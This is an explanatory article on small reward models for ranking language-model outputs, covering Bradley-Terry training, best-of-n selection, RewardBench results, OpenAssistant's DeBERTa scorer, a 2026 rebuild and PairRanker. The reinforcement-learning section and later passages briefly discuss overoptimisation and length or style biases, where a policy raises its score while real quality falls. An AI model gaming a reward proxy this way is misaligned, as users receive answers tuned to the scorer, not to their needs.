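# Small reward models for ranking generated text: architecture, checkpoint selection and the limits they set on optimisation

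## What a reward model is, and how it is trained, tested and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score that should track how much people prefer that response. Developers use these scores either to select the best of several answers written by a language model or to train the language model, by reinforcement learning, to write high-scoring answers more often. The score stands in for human judgement, which is impractical to collect for every answer. Lambert therefore calls reward models proxy objectives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

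Public reward models differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 400 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the large ones are decoders, the kind of network that writes text in ChatGPT and its rivals. Many of the small ones are encoders such as DeBERTa, Longformer and ModernBERT, which classify text but do not normally write it. A small encoder can score an answer much faster than a large decoder. Whether its scores are good enough depends on how its developers train it and what they use it for. The basic methods of training and using reward models are much the same at every size.

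### Preference pairs

Training starts with comparisons, in which a labeller looks at a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert and colleagues describe some projects that also record ties or the strength of the preference, and some that have labellers rank four or more responses at once. Developers then convert the results into trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the manual for a widely used training library, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "What color is the sky?", the chosen response is "It is blue." and the rejected one is "It is green." Its sample code for a set of human votes discards ties.

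A stronger language model can also supply the labels. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, judged 270,000 pairs for one of the training sets used in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). This costs far less than paying people, but the resulting reward model learns GPT-4o's preferences, including its blind spots, and matches human preference only as far as GPT-4o does.

Human labellers disagree with each other, so no scorer can agree with all their labels. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling at 60 to 70% on two older, widely used collections, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and OpenAI's summary comparisons.

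### The Bradley-Terry loss

To turn labels into a training signal, most developers use a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so Lambert writes the strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

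P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with sigmoid(0) = 0.5. Training searches for the network weights that make the observed labels most probable. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so the loss for one pair, the quantity that training drives down, is

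loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The logarithm is the natural one. Some code uses the equivalent form log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.4 and the rejected one 0.6. The difference is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other response, the model would have given that label a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would be 1.17. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the labeller picks. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in magnitude to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. This is 0.69 for the reversed label and 0.31 for the expected one, so the reversed label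 produces a larger correction to the scores.

The loss also accounts for disagreement between labellers. If 69 out of 100 labellers prefer A and 31 prefer B, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.62, when A's score is 0.8 higher than B's. A larger gap would reduce the loss on the 69 labels but increase it by more on the other 31. A well-trained model should therefore give small gaps to pairs that divide labellers and large gaps to pairs they agree on. Even a very good model's loss will not fall to zero on noisy data.

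The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a single strength, so preferences never form a cycle. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that the model was developed for matching players in games, whereas preference data contains only sparse comparisons among a limited number of responses. The network therefore has to generalise from similar texts to score other responses. It often does this well enough, but that is an empirical finding and does not follow from the Bradley-Terry model.

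### Why only differences within one prompt count

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.4 and 10.6. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss do not change. More generally, adding a constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x leaves the loss over the whole dataset unchanged, even if the constant is different for every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason in *Helping or Herding?*.

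If a reward model gives 1.4 to an answer about cookery and 0.9 to an answer about law, that is no evidence that the cookery answer is better. Zero has no special meaning, and a score of 3 may be high for one reward model and low for another. To compare reward models' leanings, Malik and colleagues first converted each model's scores into ranks within each prompt.

The undetermined constant in the scores causes problems when several reward models are combined, because a median or minimum across them is meaningless if each has its own offset. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. Hugging Face offers the same penalty as an option, with a recommended weight of 0.01. The penalty sets the offset by convention and adds no information about whether one prompt's answers are better than another's.

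### From a transformer to a score

Encoders and decoders are both transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, which is updated layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's state draw on the states of other tokens. Every token in an encoder can draw on the whole input, while a token in a decoder can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This difference determines where a developer should attach the scoring part.

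An encoder's score is usually computed from the first token. BERT, the 2018 model from which most later encoders descend, puts a special classification token before the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the final state of this token serves as a fixed-length representation of the entire input, which a linear layer turns into a decision. For a reward model, the linear layer needs only one output, which it computes by multiplying each number in the state by a learned weight and adding up the results. That single state must contain everything relevant about the prompt and the response. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) tests ways of enriching it with states from other layers and other tokens. A simpler alternative is to pool, for instance by averaging the final states of all tokens.

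In a decoder, the first token's state cannot depend on anything after it, and only the last token's state can depend on the whole text. The standard decoder reward model in Lambert therefore takes the final state at the last non-padding token, usually the one that marks the end of the text, and passes it through the same kind of linear layer. Software adds padding tokens to bring short texts to a common length, and code that picks one of them by mistake will compute the score from the wrong state.

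The linear layer, or head, is tiny. In the default configuration on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, a hidden state has 768 numbers, so a head with one output needs 768 weights and at most one bias term. Nearly all of a reward model's ability comes from the pretrained network underneath, which developers normally keep training along with the head.

Both arrangements use pointwise scoring, meaning the network processes each response separately with the prompt, and the scores are compared afterwards. During training, both responses in a pair go through the same network, and only the loss compares their scores. In joint pairwise scoring, the network instead takes the prompt and both responses as one input and outputs which response is better. Attention can then run directly between the two responses, which should help when they differ in a single fact or line of code.

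Joint scoring takes more computation. A pointwise model needs 16 passes to score 16 candidates, but a joint model needs 120 to compare every pair, or 240 if it sees each pair in both orders. Running both orders is a sensible precaution, because the position of a response can affect the verdict. Eisenstein and colleagues did this when they used PaLM 2, a large Google model, as a judge. Each joint input is also longer, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length. The pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whereas pointwise scores always yield a ranking.

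### Splits, checkpoints and pairwise accuracy

Developers divide their labelled pairs into three splits. They use only the training split to adjust the model's weights through the loss. They use the validation split to choose among settings, training runs and saved versions of the model, and the test split only for the final measurement. They need a separate test split because choosing a model by its validation score is a mild form of fitting. The best validation score among twenty models is partly due to luck, so it overstates how good that model is.

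An epoch is one pass through the training split. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. Lambert says the most common practice is to train for one epoch to avoid overfitting, while the Hugging Face trainer defaults to three. The trainer also saves a checkpoint every 500 steps by default, and it reloads the best one at the end only if the user turns that option on.

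Reward models are usually tested by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Unlike the loss, accuracy does not depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so 1.4 against 0.6 counts the same as 0.61 against 0.60. Accuracy is also imprecise on small splits. With 1,000 pairs and a true accuracy of 69%, chance alone moves the measured figure by up to about three points either way, so a one-point lead between two models may be due to chance.

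Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes from T5, a Google transformer with both an encoder and a decoder.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts | Accuracy on helpfulness dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 220 million | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 71.4% | 69.2% |

Increasing the parameters fourteenfold added five or six points on the summaries and less than three on the dialogues. A still larger model, T5-XXL, reached 79.5% on the summaries and 71.5% on the dialogues. Size may not explain the whole jump, because it started from Google's public weights and the smaller models from the team's own pretraining. T5-XXL's result on the summaries is well above the 60 to 70% ceiling that Lambert and colleagues give for this kind of data, so that ceiling is best treated as a rough guide.

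### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the language model's weights. The language model, called the policy in this setting, generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The prompt-level constant C(x) does not affect which response is chosen, because it shifts all n scores equally.

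Selection changes the distribution of outputs. Responses that the policy writes rarely but that score well now turn up more often. Researchers measure the shift as a KL divergence: the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one has become. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The standard formula for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible response has a rank u between 0 (worst score) and 1 (best), defined so that a single sample is equally likely to have any rank in that range. The highest of n samples has a rank below u with probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

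For n = 16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats, so a selected response is typically about six times as probable as before. The value grows slowly with n, reaching 3.17 nats at n = 64 and only 5.91 at n = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most make the good output certain, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above fails here because it assumes a continuous spread of ranks. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the same text hardly ever appears twice among the n samples. Long free-form answers usually meet this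 condition, but one-word answers do not.

The same work shows that a best-of-n response beats a fresh single sample with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is 94% for n = 16. Here the winner is decided by the same score that selected the response, so the figure doesn't measure how often people would prefer it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models of the same size, started from different pretraining runs, picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, although their accuracies on validation data were almost identical. A pairwise test mixes easy and hard comparisons, whereas picking the best of 16 samples from one policy often depends on the hard ones.

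### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Best-of-n requires the policy to write n answers to every question, whereas reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, during training. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Training aims to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, so a larger β penalises moving away more strongly. Beirami and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. With β = 0.5, if two initially equally probable responses score 1.4 and 0.6, the ideal policy writes the better-scoring one about five times as often. A constant added to all the scores for a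 prompt also cancels out in this solution. The penalty keeps the policy near text it could already write well, but it does not repair errors in the reward model. A policy that moves far enough can raise its score while its real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Accuracy on a developer's own held-out pairs measures how well a reward model handles data like the data it was trained on. Comparing models from different developers requires a common test, and for a long time there was none. Several newer preference datasets had no test split. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench in 2024 to provide a common test. Each item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model is correct if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing would get about 50%. The team looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the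 preference, such as a bug or a wrong fact, to keep disagreement between labellers low.

The benchmark's core has 2,985 prompts in four sections. Chat (358 prompts) pairs good answers with clearly weaker ones. Chat Hard (456) includes well-written answers to a slightly different question. Safety (740) tests whether the reward model scores refusals higher when a request is dangerous, and answers higher when a request is harmless but contains alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct solutions with faulty ones in mathematics and six programming languages, and the two versions of the code often differ by only one or two tokens. A fifth section collects the test splits of older preference datasets and counts for half as much as the others, partly because those datasets are noisy.

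Leading models soon scored very highly on RewardBench, and in 2025 Malik and colleagues introduced a harder version, RewardBench 2. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. In five of the domains, the reward model scores four responses and must score the only correct one highest, so guessing now succeeds 25% of the time. The format can also lower a good model's score. A model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 80% of the time will rank it above all three in 40% to 80% of cases, depending on how often its errors fall on the same prompts. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark, because both the format and the prompts were harder.

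| Domain | Prompts | What separates right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Absence of factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meeting an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Math | 183 | Correct final answer |
| Safety | 450 | Refusing or complying where appropriate |
| Focus | 495 | Answering the question asked |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers against incorrect ones |

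The Ties domain is scored differently because its prompts can have several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a good reward model should give them similar scores, all above the score for "brown". The domain score reflects both whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose red scores 3.0, violet 1.0 and brown 0.6. The order is right, so pairwise accuracy detects no fault, but the gap between red and violet is 2.0 while the gap between violet and brown is only 0.4. A policy trained on such scores would learn to favour "red" more strongly than it learned to be correct.

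The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Language models also influenced the answer key. For factuality, the team kept only items on which GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed, which removed around 30%.

The benchmark predicts how well a reward model selects responses better than it predicts how useful the model is in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. They also tried 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a suite of nine tasks. Reward models that came from the same family as the policy, and whose training prompts matched those used in the reinforcement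 learning, raised that average to about 60 whether they scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. The highest-scoring reward models, at around 72, came from a different line of models, and with them the policy ended between 54 and 56.

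## OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model and a 2026 rebuild: scoring one response at a time

The simplest small reward model is an encoder that scores each response separately. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, released a widely used example in early 2023. It has 435 million parameters and is built on DeBERTa-v3-large, Microsoft's pretrained encoder. In 2026 an individual developer trained a 184-million-parameter model of the same design on a different dataset and published the results, including failed runs. Each model does fairly well on comparisons like those in its training data and much worse on others.

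### From a question and an answer to a score

OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the model's documentation page, shows the whole scoring procedure in a few lines of code. The example question asks for an explanation of nuclear fusion suitable for a five-year-old. A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, takes the question and answer as two segments and joins them with a separator token. The encoder processes both together, so the score can in principle depend on whether the answer fits the question.

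In a second example, someone just out of jail asks for suggestions about the future. The code scores a friendly reply and an insulting one in separate passes and checks that the friendly one gets the higher score.

### Four datasets with very different accuracies

OpenAssistant trained the model on four sets of comparisons: WebGPT, which contains pairs of answers that an OpenAI model wrote using a web browser; OpenAI's summary comparisons; a set of synthetic instructions and responses; and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Where a dataset had no validation split, OpenAssistant held out part of the data. The table gives pairwise accuracy on the four validation splits, in percent, for this model and four others. ELECTRA is an older encoder from Google and Stanford.

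| Model | WebGPT | Summaries | Synthetic | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 59.30 | 68.66 | 99.85 | 54.33 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 59.07 | 66.84 | 99.85 | 54.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, first version | 61.13 | 72.23 | 99.94 | 55.62 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, second version | 61.57 | 71.47 | 99.88 | 69.25 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge | 58.67 | 73.27 | 99.77 | 66.74 |

Most later work uses the second version, which has 435 million parameters. On the summaries and the Anthropic dialogues, it scores almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, although the two models were tested on different pairs. On WebGPT it is less than 12 points better than guessing, and the largest model in the table does worst there.

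In the synthetic column, all five models get at least 99.77% of the pairs right, and DeBERTa-v3-base does as well as ELECTRA-large. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones and makes the task trivial. The dataset's full name includes GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. If GPT-J wrote the rejected responses and a stronger model wrote the chosen ones, a network could get nearly every pair right by recognising GPT-J's style, without judging the content.

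Pairs like these soon contribute almost nothing to training. Once the model gives the right label a probability of 0.999, the correction from that pair is only 0.001, compared with 0.5 at the start. But whatever the model learned from them can still affect its scores for other texts. The synthetic pairs also inflate averages. The second version's mean is 75.5% over all four datasets, but 67.4% without them.

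The Anthropic column shows how the first version performed on a dataset missing from its training data. Its documentation history, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* (2023), lists only the other three datasets. The first version scored 55.62% on Anthropic's dialogues, only a little better than guessing, so training on the other three had taught it very little about Anthropic's comparisons. Adding the dialogues to the training data raised that score by almost 14 points, which shows that an encoder of this size could learn them. The WebGPT and summary scores changed by less than one point each.

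### Translated text and scrambled prompts

Machine translation, a smaller change in the data, also lowers accuracy. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested the second version of OpenAssistant's reward model on the summary comparisons after translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

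| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability the model gives to the higher-scoring response. In a well-calibrated model, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. LeVine and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. Translating the responses made the model less accurate without making it correspondingly less confident.

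Translating only the prompts made little difference. In another test, the team inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Even when the prompts were completely random, accuracy fell less than the team expected. The model seems to judge summaries largely by their own features. That can work when both responses summarise the same post, because a clumsy summary is often recognisable without the post. It will not work when two responses differ mainly in which question they answer.

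LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone. Their detector computes −log(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), which is high when both scores are low. It ranked a pair with translated responses above an ordinary pair 73% of the time, and a pair with a translated prompt above an ordinary one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This weak result is unsurprising, because the detector depends on the absolute level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined.

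### Training the 2026 model

The 2026 model is part of EvalForge, its developer's platform for judging the output of language models. It scores answers to open-ended questions that have no reference answer. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* describes adding a one-output head to DeBERTa-v3-base and training it for one epoch, with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, on 60,700 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model judged the responses.

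The learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, rose to 2 × 10⁻⁵ over the first 6% of training. A run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ collapsed, with an accuracy of 50.98% on held-out pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without held-out labels this failure would be easy to miss, because a collapsed model still returns a score for every response.

Training took about 1.7 hours on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, with inputs of up to 512 tokens. The developer had first tried 1,024 tokens, at an estimated 9 to 12 hours per epoch, but that run crashed after eight and a half hours, before saving a checkpoint.

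### What a 512-token limit hides

The limit covers the prompt and response together, and the software cuts off whatever does not fit. If two responses differ only after the cut, the model receives identical inputs and scores them the same, so it learns nothing from the pair. EvalForge checked for such pairs and found one among 62,688.

That check catches only the extreme case. In 776 of the 1,988 held-out pairs (39%), the prompt plus at least one response exceeds 512 tokens. The model then scores a truncated text, so a mistake after the cut cannot lower the score.

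When the developer raised the finished model's input limit to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 70.26% to 70.46%, a difference of about four pairs. The model had been trained only on inputs of up to 512 tokens, so training it on longer ones might have helped more.

The developer made the comparison after finding a bug. The EvalForge platform had been scoring live answers at 1,024 tokens, although training and calibration had both used 512. DeBERTa represents positions as distances between tokens, so the longer inputs caused no error. EvalForge now reads the training limit from the model's configuration file.

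### Turning a score difference into a probability

A trained network can rank responses well and still be too confident, because its score differences are too large. Temperature calibration corrects this with a single number T, by which it divides every difference:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid((r_A − r_B) / T)

The developer kept the network's weights fixed and chose the T that gave the lowest average loss on the held-out pairs. This T was 1.167, so the score differences were about 17% too large. Dividing the scores by a positive number doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, so pairwise accuracy stays the same.

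EvalForge's example question is "What causes seasons?" Answer A explains the tilt of the Earth's axis, and answer B wrongly says that the Earth gets closer to the Sun in summer. The model scores A at −1.0902 and B at −2.3133.

r_A − r_B = −1.0902 − (−2.3133) = 1.2231

1.2231 / 1.1668 = 1.048

sigmoid(1.048) = 0.74

Without the temperature, the probability would be 0.77. The formula does not work on a single score, because the developer fitted T to score differences. Dividing A's score by T and applying the sigmoid gives 0.28, but this number is meaningless as a probability that the correct answer is good.

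The 0.74 estimates only the probability that UltraFeedback's AI judge would prefer A, for responses like those in UltraFeedback. A temperature fitted to one kind of text may be wrong for another. In the translation experiment, for example, a temperature that suited the English summaries would probably have left the older model overconfident about the translated ones.

### The same two models on UltraFeedback and RewardBench 2

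The developer tested both models on 1,987 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The 2026 model ranked 70.3% of them correctly and OpenAssistant's model 60.1%, although the older model has more than twice as many parameters. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2026 model had trained on UltraFeedback and OpenAssistant's had not, and EvalForge warns against treating the result as proof that the new model is better.

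The order reverses on RewardBench 2, where the 2026 model averages 25.3 and OpenAssistant's averages 32.0. The strong decoder models score between 61 and 84. The third column of the table shows the range in which a model guessing at random would score 95% of the time, given the number of prompts in each domain.

| Domain | 2026 model | Range for guessing | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 28.8 | 21–29 | 38.5 |
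| Focus | 15.8 | 21–29 | 27.7 |
| Math | 47.1 | 19–31 | 50.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 23.1 | 18–32 | 26.9 |
| Safety | 35.8 | 21–29 | 36.7 |
| Ties | 1.4 | well below 25 | 12.0 |
| Average | 25.3 | below 25 | 32.0 |

EvalForge concludes that its model is at the level of random guessing. The model's average score supports that, but its scores vary widely by domain. It is clearly better than guessing on Math and Safety, and clearly worse on Focus. Its low score on Ties, which uses a different metric, also lowers the average. Over the other five domains it averages 30.1, compared with 36.0 for OpenAssistant's model.

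To score below guessing, a model must favour some trait that is more common in the wrong answers. In Focus, the three wrong responses answer slightly different questions, so a model that gives the prompt little weight may score each of them highly. EvalForge says its model favours longer and more elaborate answers whether or not they are correct. That bias would explain the 15.8 if the off-topic responses tend to be more elaborate, but EvalForge did not test this.

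The good results on Math may also depend partly on the style of the responses rather than their mathematics. Malik and colleagues took the Math responses from models of very different strength, and the stronger ones presumably wrote more of the correct answers, so a reward model could score higher by recognising their style. For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, and both encoders score within the range expected from guessing. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, since that domain is also hard for large decoders.

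The gap of almost seven points between the two averages has several possible causes. OpenAssistant's model is larger and was trained on four datasets instead of one. The 2026 model's developer also took OpenAssistant's scores from the official leaderboard instead of rerunning the older model. For the 2026 model, the developer had to change how the benchmark software prepared the text, because the standard format left out the separator between prompt and response. A similar mismatch could have affected the older model's result.

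The 2026 model's advantage is its low cost. EvalForge reports that it scores a response in about 40 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, with no fee per call. The benchmark run took 78 minutes on the same kind of processor, or about 2.5 seconds per prompt, so each response must have taken well over 40 milliseconds. Malik and colleagues needed about 8 minutes for a typical 8-billion-parameter model, but they used H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips.

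### Why the validation split did not reveal the problem

UltraFeedback's held-out pairs have the same mix of prompts as the training pairs, and the same kind of AI judge labelled both, so any pattern that predicts the labels in one set will also predict them in the other. Suppose the judge picked the longer response in 70% of all pairs. A model that always preferred the longer response would score 70% on both sets, but only 50% on a benchmark where length had no connection with quality.

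A larger validation split would measure the 70% more precisely, but the word-counting model would still look as good as one that had learned to judge quality. The validation accuracy of almost 100% in OpenAssistant's synthetic column is an extreme case, and probably reflects a surface pattern.

Such a split is still useful because it exposed the collapsed training run and would also show if a model had merely memorised its training pairs. To test whether what a model has learned holds elsewhere, a developer needs comparisons from a different source, with different prompts and response writers, and preferably a different judge.

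In EvalForge's one small test against human judgement, one person cast 15 blind votes between answers from two language models, and the reward model agreed with six of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 68%, so the true rate of agreement could be far below chance or nearly as high as on UltraFeedback. It would take about 200 votes to distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses. EvalForge suggests that the low agreement fits the model's bias towards elaborate answers, but 15 votes are too few to tell.

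### Adding hand-built features

The models so far take only text as input. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model and nine other networks four extra measurements of each response: its length, a toxicity score, whether it is a refusal, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. The final score combines these measurements with the encoder's hidden state, including products of the two. The rest of the design stays the same, with one score per response and the Bradley-Terry loss.

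The best result is a pairwise accuracy of 83% on Anthropic's dialogues, against a baseline of 72% from the same DeBERTa model trained on the text alone. The dialogues provided 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. The paper's other main result is an increase from 0.74 to 0.84 in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well scores separate two classes.

| Input | Pairwise accuracy |
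|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four features | 83% |

An 11-point improvement is surprisingly large for these features, because they hardly differ between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. About 72 to 73% of both groups count as refusals, similarity to the prompt is nearly identical, and most responses in both groups have toxicity scores close to zero. Oprea and Bâra argue that features which are weak alone become useful in combination. But the four features' separate gains add up to 16 points, more than their combined gain of 11, which suggests that they partly duplicate each other.

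The result is also well above the 60 to 70% ceiling that Lambert and colleagues give for this dataset, so others need to replicate it before developers rely on it. Oprea and Bâra did not test the model on any other dataset, so the gain may depend on patterns specific to Anthropic's dialogues.

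## PairRanker: comparing two responses in one pass

OpenAssistant's model and its 2026 rebuild score each response separately. PairRanker uses the same kind of encoder but takes the prompt and both responses as one input. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) present PairRanker in *LLM-BLENDER*, where it is used to pick the best of the answers from eleven language models to an instruction. Like OpenAssistant's model, it starts from DeBERTa-v3-large, so the two are nearly the same size.

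### The input, the head and the loss

The input consists of the prompt, the first candidate and the second candidate, each preceded by its own marker token. After the last layer, each marker's hidden state represents the segment that follows it. To score each candidate, the network joins the prompt marker's state to that candidate marker's state and passes the result through a small five-layer head. Jiang and colleagues also tried averaging the states and leaving out the prompt's marker, but neither worked as well.

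Attention runs between the two candidates, so each one's score depends on both. The same response might score 1.2 beside a weak candidate and −0.4 beside a strong one. Only the difference between the two scores in one input is meaningful, and it represents the network's confidence that the first candidate is better.

The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each score as a separate yes-or-no prediction:

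loss = −log sigmoid(s_winner) − log(1 − sigmoid(s_loser))

If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser −0.4, the loss is 0.263 + 0.513 = 0.776. Adding the same constant to both scores would change this loss but not the Bradley-Terry loss. The formula printed in *LLM-BLENDER* has only the winner's term, which a network could drive towards zero by giving every candidate a high score. The omission is probably a misprint, since the appendix names binary cross-entropy as the loss.

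The order of the candidates can affect the result, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled it within each training pair. They used five random pairs per prompt, and training took two days on a single graphics card.

### MixInstruct and its automatic labels

PairRanker's training labels came from an automatic metric, not from human preferences. The winner of each pair was the candidate that the metric scored as closer to a reference answer. The metric in the main experiments was BARTScore, which uses a language model called BART to estimate how probable one text is given another.

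The prompts and reference answers came from MixInstruct, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues built from four public collections of instructions. It has 100,000 training examples, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, each with answers from eleven open models such as Vicuna, Alpaca and OpenAssistant's chat model. Vicuna gave the best answer more often than any other model, but for only 21% of the prompts.

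ChatGPT compared all 55 pairs of answers to each test prompt, and the number of wins determined each answer's rank. ChatGPT also wrote about 72% of MixInstruct's reference answers, and GPT-4 another 21%. PairRanker therefore learned to prefer answers that resemble ChatGPT's, and then ChatGPT judged its choices. Jiang and colleagues could not afford a large human evaluation, so they did not test whether people would agree.

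### Does reading both responses help?

The argument for reading two responses together is that good language models often write answers of similar quality, which even people find hard to rate one at a time. Two short answers may differ by a few words that matter a great deal, and those differences should be easier to detect when the answers are side by side.

Jiang and colleagues compared PairRanker with two pointwise methods. SummaReranker reads the prompt and one candidate together and learns to separate the best candidate from the rest. SimCLS encodes the prompt and the candidate separately and scores the candidate by the similarity of the two encodings. The table shows the average rank ChatGPT gave each method's choice (lower is better) and how often that choice was among the top three.

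| Method | Average rank | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.14 | 29% |
| Always OpenAssistant's chat model | 3.90 | 52% |
| Highest BARTScore, using the reference | 3.69 | 57% |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 58% |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 61% |
| PairRanker alone | 3.20 | 65% |
| PairRanker plus answer fusion | 3.01 | 69% |

The last row is the full LLM-Blender system, in which a second model with 3 billion parameters writes a new answer from PairRanker's top three. PairRanker's own result is 3.20, which is better than choosing by BARTScore directly, even though BARTScore supplied PairRanker's labels and has access to the reference answer. Both pointwise methods also did slightly better than BARTScore. A network trained on many noisy labels can average out some of the noise.

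PairRanker does less well in direct comparisons with single models. Its choice was at least as good as the answer from OpenAssistant's chat model on 58% of prompts, while Vicuna's answer was at least as good as OpenAssistant's on 65%. This is hard to reconcile with PairRanker's average rank, which is much better than Vicuna's.

The ranking of the pointwise methods also complicates the argument for joint reading. SimCLS allows no attention between the prompt and the response, yet it beat SummaReranker, which allows it. The methods differ in their training losses as well as their inputs, and no experiment changed only whether the network received one candidate or two. The baselines also did not include a pointwise encoder trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

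Tests on older tasks partly support the argument. On news summaries, SummaReranker raised a measure of word overlap with the reference from 44.56 to 47.16, and PairRanker raised it to 47.39. On Chinese-to-English translations, which are shorter, SummaReranker raised the standard BLEU score only from 19.29 to 19.40, while PairRanker raised it to 20.47. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shorter candidates resemble each other more, which makes them harder to tell apart when they are scored one at a time.

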